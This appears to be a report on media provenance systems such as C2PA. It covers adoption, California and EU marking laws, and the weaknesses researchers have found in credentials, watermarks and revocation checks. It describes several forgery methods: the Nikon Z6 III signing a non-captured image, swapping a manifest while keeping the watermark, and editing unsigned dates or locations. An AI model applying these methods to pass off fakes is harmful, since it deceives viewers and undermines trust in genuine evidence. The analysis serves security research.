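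### Who uses Content Credentials

Ukrainian photographers were the first to use a prototype of Microsoft's tools. After Russia's invasion in 2022, they used it to show that their pictures of damage to cultural sites were not deepfakes. Ho reports that by 2024 Microsoft was offering the resulting tools to election bodies, political campaigns and journalists in a private preview.

By January 2026, Google's Pixel 10 phone and cameras such as the Nikon Z6 III, the Leica M11-P and the Canon EOS R1 offered C2PA signing. Sony had also released a professional video camera with C2PA signing for journalists. The Pixel matters most for scale because few people own high-end cameras.

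C2PA grew from nearly 100 companies in February 2024 to nearly 200 members that October. Membership is a poor measure of use because a company can join without signing any files. Young and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that, until C2PA became more common, most files a checking program examines would have no manifest, no recoverable watermark and no matching fingerprint. More than five years earlier, Aythora and colleagues had expected roughly the same in Origin's early days.

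### Laws that require marks

Until 2026, companies in most places could choose whether to mark AI output. China already required labels, and South Korea's law took effect that January. California and the European Union followed in August.

California's AI Transparency Act has applied since 2 August 2026, although Senator Josh Becker's office gave the date as 1 August in the headline of *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). Developers of AI generators must put a hidden mark in images, video and sound, and offer a free tool that reads it. From January 2027, large platforms must let users inspect provenance information. From 2028, makers of cameras and other recording devices must offer buyers the option of adding such information.

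The state changed the law within two months. An amendment known as SB 1000, which took effect on 30 September 2026, extended it from generators with more than a million monthly users to every generator available to the public in California. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that developers no longer have to offer users a visible mark. The hidden mark must work with widely recognised industry standards, a description that fits C2PA. Also on 30 September, the governor signed a ban on deleting digital watermarks, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

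In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers to mark synthetic text, images, sound and video in a machine-readable form. Under an amending regulation of July 2026, the duty has applied since 2 August to systems that came onto the market from that date, and since 2 December to older ones (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). A company that fails to comply can face a fine of €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in June, but the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 reported on 2 December that common technical standards for the marks were still unfinished (*欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%*, 2026).

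Young and colleagues object that some of these laws require more than the technology can do. California wanted both visible and hidden marks to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Novices can remove visible marks with ordinary AI tools, and skilled attackers can remove even the best hidden ones. In a 2024 competition, the winning team removed invisible watermarks from images almost perfectly, with little loss of quality.

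SB 1000 answers half of this objection by dropping the requirement for a visible mark, but it keeps the same requirement for the hidden one. According to the analysis in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), the bill's author, Josh Becker, conceded in June that some marking methods "aren't yet robust enough to withstand adversarial exploitation". The law softens the duty with the words "to the extent technically feasible". No developer can fully comply unless courts apply that phrase to durability, in which case the best available mark would be enough, even if an expert could remove it.

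The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy wanted to keep the visible mark. It told the committee that visible marks are the most accessible way for people to learn where a picture came from. Becker thought they encourage people to assume that anything unlabelled is authentic. His argument is stronger for deliberate fakes, because their makers will erase the label first, but a hidden mark doesn't help a viewer who never opens a checking tool.

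The European duty has a similar difficulty with text. Young and colleagues note that signed manifests work for text only inside formats such as PDF and Office documents, and that paraphrasing can defeat text watermarks. A sentence copied from a chatbot and reworded will usually carry no mark. The EU's requirement also applies only as far as is technically feasible, so it may require little for short passages of text.

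Young and colleagues also warned that platforms might display unsigned metadata, such as the date and camera details in an ordinary photograph, which anyone can edit. This objection still applies after California's amendment. Under SB 1000, provenance data must be in a format that complies or is interoperable with widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. Morrison Foerster mentions no signature requirement in its account of the definition, and the IPTC's ordinary photo metadata, which is unsigned, is also a widely adopted standard, so a platform could meet the definition by displaying a date that a forger had entered.

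## Where provenance fails and what has been proposed in reply

Provenance most often fails because the viewer has nothing to check. A screenshot copies a picture's pixels without its manifest, and some social media sites discard the manifest when a user uploads a file. Young and colleagues, including England, examined this and several less obvious failures in January 2026, and critics outside Microsoft have raised stronger objections.

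### Credentials that go missing

In 2025 the Washington Post tested the system on the platforms that had promised to support it. *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that only one of the eight told users the video was not real. According to a second-hand summary, *Platform Transparency Falters*, that one was YouTube, which buried the notice, while most platforms stripped or ignored the metadata. A viewer can still check a manifest if the platform ignored it without stripping it.

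In a larger test, the publication Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos made with AI tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Some failures began before the upload, because Meta did not seem to add Content Credentials to its own generator's output. Others came from mismatched formats. IPTC found that Instagram seemed to read ordinary photo metadata but not C2PA manifests, while LinkedIn seemed to do the reverse. These figures measure labelling, so they do not show how many manifests survived the upload.

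Young and colleagues shared an image from Microsoft Designer on five platforms. LinkedIn displayed the image's credential automatically. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube showed an AI label when the uploader chose one, which someone trying to deceive viewers would not do. Their report asks platforms to keep manifests, let users download them in full, and consider adding new ones when the platforms alter a file.

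Credentials can also expire. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes an image from a pilot project of Arizona's Secretary of State that passed its check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. American law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. In its reply to common criticisms, C2PA (2025) points out that a trusted time stamp keeps a manifest valid after the certificate expires, and that someone can add the stamp later while the certificate is still valid, though an archive has to remember to do this.

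### What a missing signature comes to mean

Wider adoption would help people who sign and hurt people who cannot. Suppose 90% of images are real, nobody signs a fake, and a share *s* of the real images carry signatures. The probability that an unsigned image is real is then

0.9(1 − *s*) / [0.9(1 − *s*) + 0.1].

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 images are real and that none of the 100 fakes are signed. If 5% of the real images are signed, 855 are not, so an unsigned image has about a 0.90 probability of being real. If 95% are signed, only 45 real images are unsigned, and the probability falls to about 0.31. It drops below one half once more than about 89% of real images are signed. Wider signing therefore gives viewers more reason to doubt a real image from a witness whose old phone can't sign it.

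Stripping signatures weakens this effect. If platforms removed half the signatures in the second case, the probability that an unsigned image is real would again be about 0.83. Getting platforms to preserve signatures would therefore make signatures more useful but leave witnesses with unsigned images worse off.

The calculation also treats signing as equally common everywhere. Where hardly anyone owns a phone that signs, the low value of *s* is correct, and a viewer who applies the worldwide figure will dismiss genuine footage. Young and colleagues discuss citizens who film atrocities without provenance tools, and cite a 2025 post by the human rights organisation WITNESS called "Tomorrow's Great Digital Divide". They suggest that checking tools might eventually display a message such as "provenance cannot be asserted", and that people with poor internet access need devices that sign securely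 offline. This message could backfire, since a suspicious viewer may read it as a warning.

### False claims under a valid signature

Whether a manifest was true when signed depends partly on the device. AMP assumed that legitimate publishers' machines were secure, but Young and colleagues do not assume this of ordinary computers.

On most PCs the owner has administrator rights, and an administrator can replace or modify any program, including the one that writes manifests. A security chip can stop the owner from copying the signing key but does little to control which program uses it, so his own software can still use the key to sign an AI picture as a photograph. A cloud service is safer because its administrators work for the company that runs it and want it to sign only accurate manifests.

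Phones fare better than PCs. Android and iOS can detect when an owner has taken over the operating system, and they protect apps from one another and from the owner. They can also produce cryptographic evidence that the expected signing program is running unmodified. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) explains how Google does this on the Pixel 10. A chain of checks runs from startup to the operating system, beginning with DICE, the security foundation that England promoted for tiny devices. Before issuing a certificate, Google's certificate service checks that the phone is genuine, that the request comes from a registered app, and that the phone made the signing key inside its security chip. It also checks how recently the phone received security patches.

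A secure enclave on a PC could hold both the key and the program that writes the manifest. The enclave would still sign whatever picture reached it, so the path from the camera sensor would need protection too. Young and colleagues think most applications would have to be significantly rebuilt, with parts running inside the enclave.

C2PA responds by recording the difference in the signing certificate. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* describes two assurance levels, which indicate how confident one can be that a product's signed claims reflect its intended behaviour. The program sets a maximum level for each product, and an individual copy can receive a lower one. Google's camera app had reached Level 2, the higher of the two, by September 2025. Young and colleagues say that the program has defined and enforced the levels since version 2.3 of the standard,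 but that no guidance existed on how the levels should affect what viewers see. Without such guidance, a reader may see the same icon on a picture from a well-protected phone and on one from a PC whose owner controls everything.

### The Nikon Z6 III

Nikon released a C2PA signing function for its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025. Within about a week, a photographer, Adam Horshack, had made the camera sign a picture it had not taken. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025), he moved a memory card from a camera without C2PA to the Z6 III. He then used the multiple exposure mode to overlay a picture from the card on a black frame shot with the lens cap on. The Z6 III signed the result, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's online checker accepted it.

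He later converted an AI image of a pug flying an aeroplane into Nikon's raw format and got the camera to sign that too. It was an exact digital copy, not a photograph of a screen. As heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* notes, he did not have to break the camera's cryptography. A better-protected key would not have helped, because the camera's own software signed a picture the camera had not taken.

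Nikon suspended the service and told users that it would invalidate every certificate already on a camera. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains why this was not enough. A camera that did not connect to Nikon's cloud kept its certificate and could go on signing. Its pictures would fail verification only if the verification tool checked whether the certificate had been revoked, and by default the tools did not. When Horshack forced the check, his pictures failed. He thought Nikon had done all it could, and he asked the developers of c2patool, a widely available verification tool, to make the check automatic.

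### The outside critics

Neal Krawetz, who works on image forensics at Hacker Factor, has been one of C2PA's most persistent critics. Goedecke, a blogger, reports Krawetz's objection that someone with a camera development kit can feed a camera an image in place of what its sensor captures. Krawetz is the second author of the 2026 study by Golaszewski and colleagues. Most of its authors work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one works at the National Security Agency.

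They found that Adobe's checking tool still accepted the signature on an AI image from a Z6 III months after the revocation. A second tool rejected it, but neither mentioned that the certificate had been revoked. (They date the revocation to November 2025, although Horshack's pictures were already failing forced checks in September.)

C2PA says that a product which implements its standard incorrectly will not work as intended. The critics answer that the standard itself makes revocation checks optional, so a tool can skip them and still conform. The critics have the stronger argument. C2PA does recommend that the signing program attach a statement of the certificate's status, but Nikon's certificate was good when the camera signed the pug image, so only a later check could reveal the problem.

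C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect privacy, since asking an issuer about one certificate can reveal which picture somebody is viewing. Golaszewski and colleagues propose letting tools download a list of all revoked certificates instead, which the standard forbids.

They also found that an attacker can replace a manifest's time stamp, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. An honest time-stamp authority stamps only the current time, so an attacker would probably use this to make an old picture look recent. In another test, they changed the location stored in a Pixel 10 Pro photograph. Google had left that part of the file unsigned, and a checking tool displayed the false location without warning.

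Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. The standard claims only to detect tampering with the manifest and the protected parts of the file, and part of their verdict rests on further goals they think it should meet, such as consistent time stamps and agreement between tools. The revocation problem is more serious because it also undermines the tamper detection that C2PA does claim to provide. They say that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, published in April 2026, addressed none of their concerns.

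Cruder forgeries do fail. A writer for Android Authority enlarged a dog's ear in a Pixel 10 photograph and put credentials on the altered copy. Google Photos and the Content Credentials checker both flagged it immediately.

### Attacks on what the viewer sees

A reversal attack makes authentic media appear synthetic, or synthetic media appear authentic. Young and colleagues work through three scenarios, one of which requires no false statement.

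An attacker can discredit a genuine photograph by asking an AI tool to make a trivial edit, such as changing a patch of sky. The tool accurately records that AI modified the picture. A crude checker shows the viewer only that the image is AI-generated or modified, so the attacker can dismiss the whole scene as fake. A better checker shows a thumbnail of the original and marks the edited area, so the viewer can see that only the patch of sky changed.

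In another scenario, the viewer sees an AI-generated picture with a false record that a camera took it. The attacker has stripped the original manifest and watermark, made a screen capture, and signed it with a stolen certificate. If somebody has reported the theft, a checker with a current trust list can refuse to display the record. Otherwise, even a good checker may show it.

In the remaining scenario, a genuine photograph has a false date. The camera stored the date as unsigned metadata, and the attacker edited it. A strict checker ignores unsigned metadata and shows no date, while a less careful checker shows the false date.

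Marking the edited area is the report's main remedy for misleading AI labels, but it helps only in the first scenario. The false camera record need not list any edits, and the misdated photograph has no signed record. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its importance, since removing a knife from somebody's hand changes very few pixels. Young and colleagues acknowledge that a forger can keep AI-generated pixels out of the editing history by pasting them in from elsewhere.

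They also suggest that photographers could one day keep their manifests in a shared system. If someone re-signed a photograph as synthetic, a checker could then recover the earlier, dated record. This would restore part of what AMP's ledger offered.

### Combining three methods

Young and colleagues propose linking manifests, watermarks and fingerprints so that a checker can recover a missing manifest. The service that generates a picture signs a manifest, hides an identifier in the picture as a watermark, and computes a fingerprint. It keeps a copy of the manifest in a database that can be searched by identifier or fingerprint. A checker tries the manifest in the file first, then the watermark, then the fingerprint. However it finds the manifest, the checker compares the exact hash in it with the hash of the file.

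The manifest check has three possible results, and the watermark and fingerprint checks have five each. Of the 75 combinations, the report lists 60 as possible outcomes of attacks and errors, and rates 20 of those as high confidence. In 16 of the 20, the manifest in the file is valid and its hash matches. In the other four, the manifest is missing or does not match, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches.

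The 16 combinations would pass on the manifest alone, so the watermark adds four and the fingerprint adds none. These numbers count cases, not pictures. The four cover files whose manifest somebody has stripped or replaced without changing the picture. If a platform also recompresses the picture, or someone takes a screenshot of it, the watermark may survive, but the exact hash will not match and the result drops to low confidence. Watermarks therefore solve much less of the problem of stripped manifests than one might hope.

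Young and colleagues recommend showing the public only high-confidence results and keeping weaker clues, such as a fingerprint match, for forensic investigators. This avoids misleading people, but many viewers will then see nothing even when the checker has found a good lead.

The 60 combinations, which Young and colleagues say are not exhaustive, omit an important conflict. A forger could leave the watermark in an AI picture but replace the manifest with a validly signed one that lists a camera as the source. The new manifest matches the file, so a checker following the report's sequence stops there and never reads the watermark, which would have led to the original record. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) examines contradictions between manifests and watermarks, and warns that C2PA used in isolation can authenticate misleading claims.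 Reading the watermark every time would expose this forgery but would make checking somewhat slower.

Their analysis also assumes that a secure online service both made and signed the picture, which leaves out ordinary cameras. Even then, they expect that state-level attackers could defeat all three methods, however well built, so layering them mainly defends against less capable attackers.

### How viewers respond

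Even a mark that works perfectly can mislead people who misread it. Most of the experiments tested warnings and AI labels, so they provide only indirect evidence about signed provenance. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews research on the implied truth effect, in which warnings on some items made the unlabelled ones seem more credible, even after researchers had explained the labelling policy. It also describes an experiment in which Jakesch and co-workers presented identical human-written Airbnb profiles as the work of either people or AI. Attributing the profiles to AI lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI writing.

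The effect of labels varies by medium. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports that Li and Yang found labels on text had no significant effect on perceived accuracy, credibility or willingness to share. Wittenberg and colleagues found that labels generally reduced belief in AI-generated pictures. Their experiment could not test harmless posts with AI pictures or false posts with genuine photographs, so it does not show whether labels make people better judges or just more suspicious of anything labelled.

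Google responds to the implied truth effect by attaching credentials to every JPEG photograph taken with the Pixel 10's camera app, as well as to AI edits. Lynch and Hanna want people to distinguish media with verifiable proof of how it was made from media without it. That may stop viewers treating every unlabelled picture as real, but it encourages them to treat real pictures from people who cannot sign as fake. Young and colleagues call for research on how viewers respond to a mixture of signed and unsigned media.

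### Privacy

Signing also creates information about the people who sign. The World Privacy Forum describes C2PA as a new source of data to store and use. If a photographer signs all her pictures with one key, anyone can link the pictures she posts anonymously to those she posts under her name. The Pixel 10 avoids this by using a new key and certificate for each photograph, and Google's service checks the phone without identifying its owner.

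This protection may make it hard to revoke only the certificates from a phone that an attacker has taken over, if nobody can tell which certificates came from the same phone.
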